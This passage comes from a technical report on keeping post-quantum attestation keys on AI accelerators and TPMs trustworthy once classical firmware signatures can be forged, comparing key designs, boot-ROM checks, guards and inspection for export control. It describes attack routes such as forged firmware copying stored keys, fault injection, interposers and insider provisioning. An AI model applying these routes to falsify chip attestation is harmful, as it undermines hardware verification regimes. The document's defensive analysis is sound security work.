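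| Harm | What the record can reveal | What the record can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Overlapping reports under one key | A copy that answers while the original chip is switched off |
| Misuse in place | The date and contents of any replacement key | Whether the firmware hash in a signed report is true |
| Destruction | The month in which a known chip stopped answering | Whether the owner, an intruder or an ordinary fault caused it |

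The original entry is still true, since chip X did certify the key on the recorded date. Reports timestamped before the firmware was forged also keep their value as evidence. Later reports are in doubt, and the verifier doesn't know exactly when the forgery happened.

### How four key designs compare

| Design | Can forged firmware copy the key? | Can forged firmware sign with it? | Does the key survive a genuine update? |
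|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usable but not readable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Derived from a version number or the signer's identity | Yes | Yes | Only if those inputs stay the same |
| Derived from the firmware's measurement | No, if it replaces measured code | No, if it replaces measured code | No, if the update changes measured code |

AMD's early server processors show the weakness of the first design. Their Chip Endorsement Key never changed, and firmware that ran after the boot ROM could access it. Shen and Qin explain that once an attacker had extracted the key, firmware updates couldn't repair the loss. A post-quantum key in encrypted flash would be no safer if the chip decrypts it for any firmware with a valid signature.

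Hardware can keep a key away from firmware. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, hides its root key from software. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, its key manager can also feed a derived key directly to a cryptographic engine. Forged firmware on such a chip couldn't extract the key. The attacker would have to keep the chip running and forward each challenge to it, which might add enough delay for a timing check to detect. But the attacker could avoid the delay by having the chip sign a replacement key. The hardware therefore protects the identity only if the registry requires more than the old key's signature to accept a replacement.

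Accelerators already in service probably can't offer even this barrier for an ML-DSA key, because their firmware has to compute the signature and must hold the private key in memory while it does. A manufacturer can hide the key from the layers above the signing layer, but not from the signing layer itself. If an attacker can replace that layer, the second design therefore gives a retrofitted key no more protection than the first.

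### Working through a measurement-bound key

The fourth design uses the DICE derivation, in which each layer's secret depends on a hash of its code. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this formula for the first step, here with S₀ for the device secret and F₁ for the first measured firmware:

**S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁))**

HMAC is a keyed hash, and S₀ is the key. Suppose the attacker writes malicious firmware F₁′ and forges the manufacturer's signature on it.

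1. The boot ROM checks the signature, finds it valid and prepares to start F₁′.
2. It hashes the code. Because F₁′ differs from F₁, H(F₁′) differs from H(F₁).
3. It computes S₁′ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁′)), locks S₀ until the next reset, and passes S₁′ to the malicious firmware.
4. The malicious firmware can generate a perfectly good ML-DSA key from S₁′, but it isn't the enrolled key.

The chip runs the attacker's code, but it can't answer a challenge as chip X. To recover S₁, the attacker would need either the device secret or malicious firmware with the same hash as F₁. Forging signatures doesn't help the attacker get either one. With SHA-384, a quantum computer would need about 2¹⁹² steps to find firmware with a matching hash.

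The device secret may be the weaker point. The Trusted Computing Group notes that no derived key can be stronger than the secret it comes from. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed specification for such chips, requires the secret to have at least 256 random bits. An attacker with their own quantum computer could guess a 128-bit secret in about 2⁶⁴ steps, using that computer to test guesses against the chip's public key.

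How far the protection extends depends on where the enrolled key sits. Suppose a small, fixed layer F₂ holds it only long enough to certify a temporary key and the measurement of the next layer, F₃:

| Layer the attacker replaces | S₁ | S₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | Changes | Changes | The chip can't produce the enrolled key |
| F₂ | Unchanged | Changes | The chip can't produce the enrolled key |
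| F₃ | Unchanged | Unchanged | The enrolled key certifies a temporary key along with the true hash of the forged F₃ |

In the last case, the verifier rejects the chain because, although valid, it contains an unfamiliar hash. This is much better than with a stored key, which the forged F₃ could use to sign anything. The remaining harm is mostly temporary, because reinstalling the genuine firmware restores the enrolled key. But if the forged firmware can permanently change fuses, it might damage S₀ or raise the minimum version that the chip will start, and the genuine release would then no longer yield the key.

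The H100 may already treat its classical attestation key similarly. Gu and colleagues say the chip derives that key from measurements and mention that it measures certain security fuses, but they don't make clear whether the firmware's hash is also an input. If the key depends only on the fuses, forged firmware would obtain the same key as genuine firmware.

### When the binding fails

#### The genuine firmware has a flaw

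An attacker who finds a bug in F₁ or F₂ can extract the secret without forging anything, by running the genuine code, which receives the right secret, and exploiting the bug. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks this secret may be open to impersonation. A later update gives the chip new secrets, but the attacker keeps the old key and can use it until the registry revokes it.

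#### The measuring code is itself updatable

The engine that computes S₁ doesn't measure itself. The Trusted Computing Group permits manufacturers to update it, and says that users must trust those updates because they leave the derived secret unchanged. If a classical signature authorises the update, a forger can replace the engine, read S₀ and compute every key derived from it, while every measurement still looks right.

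Google describes how a manufacturer can retrofit the derivation to existing hardware by having early firmware read a secret from storage and lock it until the next reset. It cautions that the method works only with a "robust verified boot system", and that changes to this firmware don't affect the derived secrets. A chip without built-in support can therefore gain a key that is nominally bound to measurements, while the code that takes those measurements still depends on the signature that the attacker can forge.

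#### The key depends on a version number

AMD replaced its unchanging key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root secret T₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

**Tᵢ₋₁ = H(Tᵢ)**

Firmware with version number 10 receives T₁₀. It can compute T₉ and every lower value from that, but not T₁₁. AMD designed it this way so that an attacker who exploits a flawed old release can't sign as a newer one.

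An attacker who forges firmware chooses its version number. A high number gives access to the secrets for all lower ones, including the version that was running at enrolment, so the forged firmware doesn't have to be old. The attacker can't choose a hash in the same way. According to Shen and Qin, the seeds from which the processor makes its signing keys also yield the keys for older versions, by design. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, says that knowing the key for one version doesn't help anyone compute the key for another, but that is true of the finished signing key, not the seeds.

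Shen and Qin also recovered the root secret from a 2021-generation chip, among the first processors to use the scheme, with software alone. An attacker who had the secret could use it to forge reports for any firmware version. The key is exactly as strong as the hardware and firmware around it, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*.

#### The key depends on who signed the firmware

Google's profile defines two secrets with different purposes:

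**Attestation secret = KDF(S₀, H(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden inputs))**

**Sealing secret = KDF(S₀, H(authority, mode, hidden inputs))**

"Authority" means the public keys that may sign the firmware, and "mode" records whether the device is in normal, debug or recovery operation. The sealing secret does not depend on the code, so that a device can still decrypt its stored data after an update. OpenTitan also has both kinds. Its sealing keys depend on a tag in the firmware's signed description, and the manufacturer can use the same tag in each release.

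The enrolled key needs to be derived from the attestation secret, not the sealing secret. Forged firmware appears to come from the same authority as genuine firmware and can carry the same tag, so it would receive the same sealing secret. Using the attestation secret is less convenient, because a key derived from the sealing secret would survive every update.

#### Every genuine update changes the key

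That inconvenience also creates an opening for an attacker. If a lower layer has the old key sign the new one automatically whenever the boot ROM accepts new firmware, a forged update would receive a properly certified successor to the enrolled key, and the derivation would provide no protection.

The signed replacement must therefore include the new firmware's hash, and someone must check it against a list that the attacker can't forge. A manufacturer that changes the relevant layer four times a year for eight years would create 32 such replacements per chip, and wrongly accepting one would be enough to give an attacker the chip's identity. Putting the enrolled key in a layer that never changes avoids all 32 replacements, but makes any flaw in that layer permanent.

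### BlueField-3: correct hashes in a forged certificate

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 already ties its certificates to firmware hashes. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six:

| Certificates | When they originate | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Supplied with the BlueField-3 image | Upper part of the chain |
| L4 | At production, in write-protected memory | Links the device to the upper certificates |
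| L5 | At each start | Contains a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and first updatable firmware |
| L6 | At each start | Contains a SHA-384 hash of the running firmware, and certifies the key that signs the device's measurements |

NVIDIA doesn't name the signature algorithm. BlueField-3 went on sale before the main post-quantum standards appeared, so the chain is almost certainly classical.

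An attacker may be able to forge the firmware signature but not the certificates, perhaps because NVIDIA used different algorithms for the two. Secure boot then fails to stop the forged firmware, but the device's hardware root of trust records the firmware's true hash in L5. Attestation still works, because the verifier compares that hash with NVIDIA's reference value, finds a mismatch and rejects the device.

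Suppose the attacker can also forge a signature from the key that L4 certifies. They can then write their own L5 and L6 certificates, with keys they choose, and copy in the genuine hashes from NVIDIA's reference files. This lets them sign a report that describes up-to-date firmware, without needing a BlueField-3. They don't have to break SHA-384, because they put the right hash in a false certificate instead of building firmware that matches it.

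Adding more measurements to the report wouldn't help. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what one of the company's network adapters reports: hashes of firmware and settings, version numbers, the status of any debugging permissions, and a second copy of the hashes in L5 and L6. A verifier can use the second copy to catch inconsistencies, but a forger would make both copies match.

Whether an enrolled ML-DSA key could repair the chain depends on the key's position. If the running firmware held the key and used it to sign the final report, the verifier would know which key had signed, but would still have only L5 and L6 as evidence of which firmware controlled that key. Forged firmware with access to the key could sign a report of "good firmware", and the classical certificates would appear to confirm it.

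If the device instead derived the ML-DSA key from the measurement in L5, a correct answer to a challenge would itself be evidence that the first firmware was genuine, because other firmware couldn't produce the key. BlueField-3 follows a draft standard for this kind of evidence, called implicit identity-based attestation. The ML-DSA key would also have to sign the hash of the running firmware, replacing the classical signature on L6. No link from the device secret up to the report could remain classical, because a forger needs only one classical link.

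### Who is attacking, and with how much time

A remote intruder has the fewest options, because they need control of the host to load firmware, can't open the chip, and face an owner who wants to remove them. If the key is measurement-bound, the chip stops answering correctly while the forged firmware is running, which alerts the owner, and it recovers when the owner reinstalls the genuine release. If the key is stored, the intruder can copy it and still have the copy after the owner cleans the machine.

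A thief has the chip but limited time to use it, because an honest owner will report the theft and the registry can suspend the identity. Physical access makes hashing less relevant, because someone who extracts the device secret can compute any key that the chip derives from it, for any firmware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that *fault injection*, which disturbs a processor electrically so that it makes a mistake, exposed the fused secrets behind AMD's endorsement keys.

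An insider in the supply chain can act before enrolment and may not need to forge anything. Someone with access to the manufacturer's signing system could get malicious firmware signed and added to the list of good releases. The chip would then bind its new key to that firmware, and every later check would succeed. An insider could also copy device secrets at the factory. Google's profile allows the factory to generate each secret outside the chip and destroy its own copy afterwards, but customers have to trust that the factory did destroy it. The profile's alternative combines a random value from inside the chip with one from the factory, so an insider who records the factory's values can't compute the secret.

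The hardest case is the chip's owner, who is the adversary in export control and in any treaty that limits computing. The owner controls the host, has the chip for its whole working life, and won't report anything suspicious. Most published security claims don't cover this attacker. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model leaves out attacks that open the chip package, on the grounds that they are highly impractical. Shen and Qin write that physical attacks are generally out of scope for this kind of technology. Those exclusions are reasonable for protecting a tenant's data from a cloud company's staff, but much less so when a company or a government has years to work on hardware in its own building.

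An owner could also ruin 50 chips out of 10,000 while learning to extract the device secret and lose only half a per cent of the fleet. If extraction then took a technician one day per chip, the whole fleet would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 person-years. With a stored key and forged firmware, the owner could copy all 10,000 keys over the data centre's network in a night. Binding the key to a measurement would make it much harder to falsify an entire fleet, because the owner would have to work on one chip at a time. It wouldn't protect a few hundred valuable chips from a determined smuggler, because a day's skilled labour costs little compared with an advanced accelerator.

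Under a treaty, the chips' owner might be a state that has secretly broken classical signatures. It would have forged firmware and unlimited access to the chips, while the other side still trusted the firmware check. An outside verifier who can't visit the building sees only the signed reports, and on a chip with a stored key, the owner's firmware writes those reports.

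## Protecting enrolled keys when the firmware check is classical

Forged firmware can reach an enrolled key only because the boot ROM requires nothing more than a classical signature. Vendors and owners can reduce that risk before attackers can forge these signatures. After that, they lose most of their options, because an attacker's firmware will pass the same check as the vendor's fixes.

### Switching on a check that is already in the silicon

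The best protection is to add a post-quantum signature check to the boot ROM. Firmware then needs both a classical signature and a post-quantum one, so forging the classical signature alone isn't enough. This stops remote intruders, thieves and dishonest owners who rely on forged signatures, but not anyone who extracts the enrolled key with laboratory equipment or exploits a bug in genuine firmware.

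No update can add a check to a boot ROM, but several designs already include one, and on some chips it is switched off. (XMSS, in the table, is a hash-based scheme similar to LMS.)

| Root of trust | Signatures it checks | Who turns on the post-quantum check |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 1.x | P-384, with LMS as an option | Whoever programs the fuse |
| Caliptra 2.x | P-384, plus LMS or ML-DSA-87 | Nobody, since it is always on |
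| OpenTitan (Earl Grey chip) | P-256, with SLH-DSA as an option | The manufacturer |
| HP Endpoint Security Controller Gen5 | RSA plus LMS | Nobody on PCs, the customer on printers |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | RSA, P-256, P-521 or XMSS | The device maker, by fusing an XMSS key |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor | Any one of 16 keys | The device maker, by including an XMSS key and revoking the rest |

Caliptra is the most relevant to AI data centres. The Open Compute Project lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. NVIDIA contributed to the specification but isn't on that list, and no public document seems to show a post-quantum check in the H100's boot ROM.

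According to CHIPS Alliance, one fuse setting in version 1.x selects either P-384 alone or P-384 together with LMS. The chip also holds a fused hash of the vendor's four P-384 keys and 32 LMS keys, so the vendor must create the LMS keys before fusing the chip. CHIPS Alliance's description of the version 1.0 ROM doesn't specify whether the hash covers the LMS keys when the LMS check is off. If the hash omits them, turning on the check could permanently stop the chip from starting, because fuses can't be reset. The vendor should therefore test the change on a spare chip first.

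Caliptra 2.x always requires two signatures. An owner can program in the field the fuse that selects LMS or ML-DSA, but the vendor has in effect already chosen, because its key hash is fixed at manufacture and covers only one of the two. Caliptra can also check a signature from the chip's owner, whose key hash can be programmed after delivery. This protects an honest owner from an insider at the manufacturer, because the vendor's signature alone is no longer enough.

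The older version's LMS option covers only Caliptra's own firmware. The rest of the chip may still start with a classical check, so a forger could run code on the main processors. That code couldn't read Caliptra's identity keys, and a verifier could detect it from its measurement if fixed code had taken that measurement. Version 2.x adds a larger design in which Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware.

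OpenTitan's ROM has included a check for hash-based SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+) signatures since the first Earl Grey chips. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, from the company zeroRISC, reports that engineers proposed the check in late 2022, seven months before the ROM design froze. They made the chip require both the classical and SLH-DSA signatures so that a bug in the new code would not weaken the old protection. Checking the SLH-DSA signature takes about 9.3 milliseconds. According to OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, only one value in the chip's one-time memory disables the check, so a corrupted setting would tend to leave it on.

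OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the manufacturer loads the keys and decides whether to turn on the SPHINCS+ check. An owner whose chip arrived with the check off therefore relies on P-256 alone, which is a poor position after December 2026. The first chips also use a draft version of SPHINCS+ that is incompatible with the final standard, so their vendor has to keep the old signing software working for as long as the chips are in service.

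HP puts the firmware check in a controller separate from the PC's main processor. HP introduced the check in March 2024 in business PCs, where it is always on. A year later HP added it to printers, where the customer has to configure it. HP kept RSA alongside LMS partly to preserve existing certifications, according to PQShield's *No-Regrets Migration*. An AI server maker could use the same arrangement.

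NVIDIA's small Jetson computers show why the chip has to require both signatures. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* explains how a device maker can give an Orin an XMSS key instead of a classical one. An Orin fused that way never accepts a classical signature, but one already fused with RSA can't switch to XMSS. A Thor accepts any of its 16 keys, so adding an XMSS key provides no protection until the device maker revokes every classical key. The 16th key can't be revoked, so it has to be the XMSS key, and the device maker must have enabled revocation when it fused the chip. The device maker should also test whether XMSS works on Thor, because NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* mentions XMSS only for Orin.

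Most of the difficulty falls on whoever signs the firmware. With LMS or XMSS, the vendor could accidentally reuse a one-time key if it signs a release, loses the machine and restores a backup that doesn't record the signature. Axel Poschmann of the cryptography company PQShield warned in January 2025 that the rules didn't allow backups of LMS keys and that there was no practical signing hardware for LMS or XMSS. OpenTitan's developers accepted signatures of about 8 KB to avoid these problems, as *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* explains. Newer SLH-DSA settings reduce signature size by 58% and verification time by 79%, according to *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, but using them requires a new ROM.

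### Adding a check in updatable firmware

On other chips, the vendor can add a post-quantum check to the first firmware that the boot ROM loads. Espressif (2026), which makes inexpensive wireless microcontrollers, built a prototype in which the ROM checks a classical signature on the bootloader, and the bootloader then checks a post-quantum signature on the application. Microsoft is adding comparable start-up checks to PCs, combining ML-DSA-87 with P-384. They will be optional in Windows 27H2 and the default in 2028, according to Linington, in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*. The firmware that performs these checks is itself updatable.

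An attacker who can replace that firmware can remove the check:

1. They copy the genuine bootloader and delete the post-quantum check.
2. They forge the vendor's classical signature on the altered bootloader.
3. The boot ROM accepts the signature and starts it.
4. The altered bootloader starts whatever application the attacker wants.

Each image verifies only the next one, so adding a post-quantum check of the application to the bootloader doesn't strengthen the classical check of the bootloader itself. On its own, the added check stops only an attacker who can replace the application but not the bootloader.

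The post-quantum signature check is more useful if the enrolled key depends on a hardware measurement of the firmware layer that contains the check, because an attacker who deletes the check then loses access to the key. If the attacker leaves the check in place, the next layer needs a valid post-quantum signature. The vendor gets most of the benefit of a new boot ROM, as long as it never has to change the layer that contains the check. This requires one firmware release and some memory, so it is probably the best option for chips whose hardware takes the measurement.

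Fatnassi, Belloy and colleagues at the Swiss research centre CSEM tested hash-based signature checks on small devices by adding the SPHINCS+ signature scheme to MCUboot, an open-source bootloader. *Resilient cryptography for Internet of Things devices* (2025) reports that a hardware accelerator for hashing made the checks up to 10.9 times faster. It cut the time to start a device with 256 KB of firmware from over four seconds to under 0.4 seconds.

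The slower figure would be tolerable for a data-centre chip that rarely restarts, so a vendor could use this approach without new hardware. With masking against side-channel attacks, the accelerator needs about 74,000 logic gates, which a vendor can't add to a finished chip. A signature check handles no secrets, so it has little need for masking, but masking is important if the same circuit also derives the enrolled key.

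### Guarding the flash memory from outside

A separate controller can protect a chip that starts from flash memory on the circuit board. The controller sits on the wires between the chip and the flash. It holds the chip in reset, reads the firmware, checks a post-quantum signature, and lets the chip start only if the signature is valid. While the chip is running, the controller blocks unauthorised writes to the flash. This stops a remote intruder who has taken over the server's management controller from rewriting the flash.

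The guard has its own boot ROM. If that ROM accepts classical signatures, the attacker can forge firmware for the guard first. A board maker therefore needs a guard with post-quantum secure boot, such as the programmable chips described in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026). Adding one to a finished server usually means replacing a circuit board.

A guard also has to cover all the firmware. A guard on the flash would miss the part of an H100's firmware that comes from the host. The operator could make the host check a post-quantum signature before loading the driver, but an attacker who controls the host can turn that check off.

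External guards are weak against people with physical access. The Open Compute Project warns that reasonably skilled attackers can defeat a separate root of trust with an interposer, a small circuit inserted into the wires. The interposer can send the genuine firmware to the guard and then send a forged version to the chip. A thief with enough time could install one, and a dishonest owner could install them in every server in the building.

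Intel has proposed putting a security chiplet inside the processor's package to control how the processor starts. Eames (2025), in *Configurable Cryptographic Controller Die (C3D)*, describes a chiplet of about 4 by 2 millimetres. Its reprogrammable circuits have two slots for cryptographic algorithms, so Intel's customers could replace a broken algorithm in the field. The wires between the chiplet and the processor would be much harder to reach than wires on a circuit board.

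C3D was at technology readiness level 2 in April 2025, meaning it was a concept rather than a working prototype. Intel intends it to be compatible with existing product designs, but nobody can add a chiplet to a processor that has already left the factory.

### Locking the firmware after a last update

If nobody can change the firmware, a forged signature on new firmware is useless. A vendor could issue a final release, check it thoroughly and then lock it. The strength of the lock depends on where it is:

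- **In the flash chip.** Many flash chips can permanently refuse writes to part of their memory. This stops a remote intruder, but someone with a soldering iron can fit a different flash chip.
- **In the processor's fuses.** The processor stores a hash of the permitted firmware and starts nothing else. This also defeats a replaced flash chip, but the boot ROM has to support it.

Raising the minimum firmware version doesn't protect enrolled keys, because a forger can write any version number. Revoking all the firmware signing keys would stop genuine firmware as well as forgeries, since the boot ROM checks the firmware's signature at every start.

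Locking the firmware prevents future security fixes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a serious flaw in the locked firmware. Over eight years, the chance that somebody finds at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A flaw in genuine firmware can expose the enrolled key without any forgery, so locking everything may only replace the risk of forged firmware with the risk of unpatched flaws.

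Locking only a short first layer that contains a post-quantum signature check is better, because the vendor can still update everything above it. With less locked code, the yearly risk might be 2% instead of 10%, and the eight-year risk would fall to about 15%. These rates are assumptions, but they show why the locked layer should be as small as possible. The vendor should also publish the layer's code well before locking it, so that outsiders have time to find mistakes.

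A lock suits chips that store all their firmware on the board. An accelerator that receives firmware from its host at every start has no stored copy to lock, so it would need the fuse version.

### Custody, seals and inspection

An operator can also keep attackers away from the chips. This works with any chip, and it may be the only measure available for accelerators that load firmware from the host. The operator restricts who can enter the room, isolates the management network and puts numbered seals on the servers for inspectors to check later.

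The sealed area has to include the host, its storage and every port through which someone could load software, because an attacker who controls the host can load forged firmware without breaking seals on the accelerators. The inspector should also restart the machine with firmware brought from outside and, where possible, read the flash directly instead of relying on the chip's own report.

If inspectors check a random sample, the sample size depends on how much cheating they need to find. In a fleet of 10,000 chips with 100 compromised, checking about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised chip. If only 10 are compromised, the same chance requires checking about 2,600. A regulator worried about a few chips being diverted therefore has to inspect a large part of the fleet.

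Inspection can also come after an attacker has copied a key, in which case the registry has to revoke that key. Custody works best while the operator is waiting for replacement hardware. It needs continuous outside supervision to protect against a dishonest owner, because the owner chooses the guards.

### When a TPM counts as upgradable

The Trusted Computing Group counts a TPM as "PQC-upgradable" only if its upgrade process is itself quantum-safe. This rule excludes many TPMs that have enough memory and computing power for ML-DSA but check their updates with RSA or elliptic curves, even if their makers have the new firmware ready.

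Even if an update signed in 2026 is genuine, an attacker could use the same classical update path in 2035 to replace the firmware and reach the new key. Protecting the key therefore depends on whether the first update can close that path. If the code that checks updates is in updatable firmware, the maker may be able to replace it with a post-quantum version, but the classical path stays open if the boot ROM does the checking.

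The rule doesn't explicitly cover closing the old path in this way. A registrar could accept such a TPM if the maker documents the change, independent testers confirm that the old path is gone, and the update arrived before the forgery date. Installing the ML-DSA firmware shouldn't be enough by itself.

Most TPMs already in service probably lack post-quantum checks on firmware updates, because such checks are recent. An Infineon TPM for use with Jetson Thor may be an exception, since Industry EMEA reports that its updates have post-quantum protection. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a TPM's post-quantum readiness doesn't make the whole platform ready, so a server with such a TPM can still contain accelerators that accept forged firmware.

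### Starting from a hash and a secret instead of a signature

Another approach avoids firmware signatures. MME Consortium's *Enabling Post-Quantum Security on Non-Post-Quantum Devices* describes PROTECT, a design by the engineering firms Rickert-Areno and IC-Safety that Intel's C3D project also uses. PROTECT encrypts the firmware and makes the decryption key depend on both the encrypted file and the individual chip.

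The chip's contribution comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing differences. With E as the encrypted firmware, H₁ and H₂ as two hash functions, and c and s as stored values, the steps are roughly:

1. The chip computes H₁(E), combines it with c and sends the result to the PUF, which returns a response R.
2. It combines R with H₂(E) to get a pool of random-looking bits, P.
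3. It combines P with s to recover the decryption key.
4. It decrypts the firmware and starts it.

If an attacker changes one bit of E, both hashes change and the chip computes the wrong key. Copying everything to another chip also fails, because that chip's PUF gives a different response. Neither protection relies on a signature that an attacker could forge.

PROTECT's developers say they have completed versions for several Microchip FPGAs and are working on versions for Xilinx and Altera FPGAs. PROTECT can run on hardware already in service because FPGAs are chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. An H100 has no comparable reconfigurable logic, so PROTECT can't protect it directly, though it could protect an FPGA used as an external guard.

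The hardest part is securing PROTECT itself. If an attacker can load altered logic that performs the same steps and then reveals the key, encrypting the firmware is no defence. The developers say a patented mechanism prevents this but leave its details to a separate document. They also provision devices in a trusted facility and lock the configuration afterwards. New firmware changes both hashes, so each device needs a new stored value, which makes frequent updates burdensome. This account comes from people who sell the design, so a buyer has reason to ask for independent tests, especially of the self-protection mechanism.

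### Restoring a device after a compromise

In *Device Boot-up Security Restoration with Post-Quantum Split-key KEM*, Huawei researchers Ahola, Ekberg and Sovio propose selling devices that start with a classical check but contain enough post-quantum cryptography to recover after someone breaks that check.

Simply installing classical and post-quantum keys side by side doesn't work, because forged firmware could read the post-quantum secrets too. Ahola and colleagues therefore split an ML-KEM private key between the device and its user. They assume that the attacker has already read the device's half, that the user's half is still secret, and that the boot ROM is sound. Recovery works like this:

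1. The user starts the device in emergency download mode, in which the boot ROM runs before any compromised firmware.
2. The user supplies the other half of the key.
3. The device and the manufacturer's supply chain use both halves to authenticate each other and set up an encrypted connection.
4. The manufacturer sends new firmware over that connection.
5. The device installs it without leaving emergency mode.

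An attacker who has only the device's half of the key can't complete the third step. The team reports that the split version of ML-KEM performs about as well as ordinary ML-KEM. The formal proof for the connection assumes that the split key is secure, so outside cryptographers still need to study that new component.

The manufacturer has to put the recovery code in the boot ROM and the device's half of the key in the hardware before selling the chip, so the method only works for future accelerators. For export control, the regulator or manufacturer should hold the user's half, because the user may be the attacker. Even then, a dishonest owner could refuse to start the recovery.

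If the attacker copied the enrolled key, the restored chip also needs a new key, and somebody has to confirm which chip receives it. The recovery procedure would work well during an inspection, when the inspector has the chip at hand.

### Regular key renewal

Replacing keys frequently limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Fatnassi and colleagues built a system on Amazon's cloud service that automatically replaces device certificates. It also uses a ratcheted channel, which keeps changing its secret keys so that an attacker who loses access to the device eventually can't follow the communication. They estimate that weekly renewal can add as little as $0.0001 per device in cloud fees, or about $1 for 10,000 devices.

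Renewing an enrolled chip's main identity key every week would be a mistake, because each replacement is another opportunity for an attacker to use forged firmware. It would also add 52 signed replacements per chip each year. Each replacement takes 11,846 bytes with ML-DSA-87, so ten million chips would add about 6.2 TB a year to a registry that otherwise needs 73 GB.

Frequent renewal suits the temporary keys that the enrolled key certifies for daily reports, because a stolen key soon expires. This helps against a remote intruder who gets in briefly, but not against an owner whose forged firmware stays on the chip.

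### Choosing a measure

Sometimes replacing the chip is the only adequate answer. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, replacing 10,000 would cost $300 million, so most operators will wait until the chips are due for retirement. They can start with chips outside their control, and can replace a cheap part such as a TPM module earlier. The new part's boot ROM must require a post-quantum signature on its firmware, and that check must be switched on. A chip that supports ML-DSA only in its firmware would have the same weakness as the old one.

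The table gives the best measure available before the forgery date. "Suspend" means suspending the chip's identity in the registry as soon as someone reports a theft.

| Type of chip | Remote intruder | Thief | Dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum check in the boot ROM, switched on | Keep it on | Keep it on and suspend | Keep it on and inspect for physical tampering |
| The same check, switched off but still selectable | Switch it on | Switch it on and suspend if stolen | Switch it on in front of an inspector |
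| Classical boot ROM, with a key tied to a hardware measurement of the first firmware | Add a post-quantum check to that firmware, then leave it unchanged | The same, and suspend | The same, with inspections, and replace the most valuable chips |
| Classical boot ROM, with a stored key and all firmware in flash | Lock a small first layer, or add an external guard | Suspend | Replace the chip, with supervised custody until then |
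| Classical boot ROM, with a stored key and firmware from the host | Isolate the host and control who can load firmware | Suspend | Replace the chip, with the host under supervised custody until then |
| TPM with a classical update path | Close that path if the maker can, otherwise replace the TPM | Suspend | Replace the TPM |
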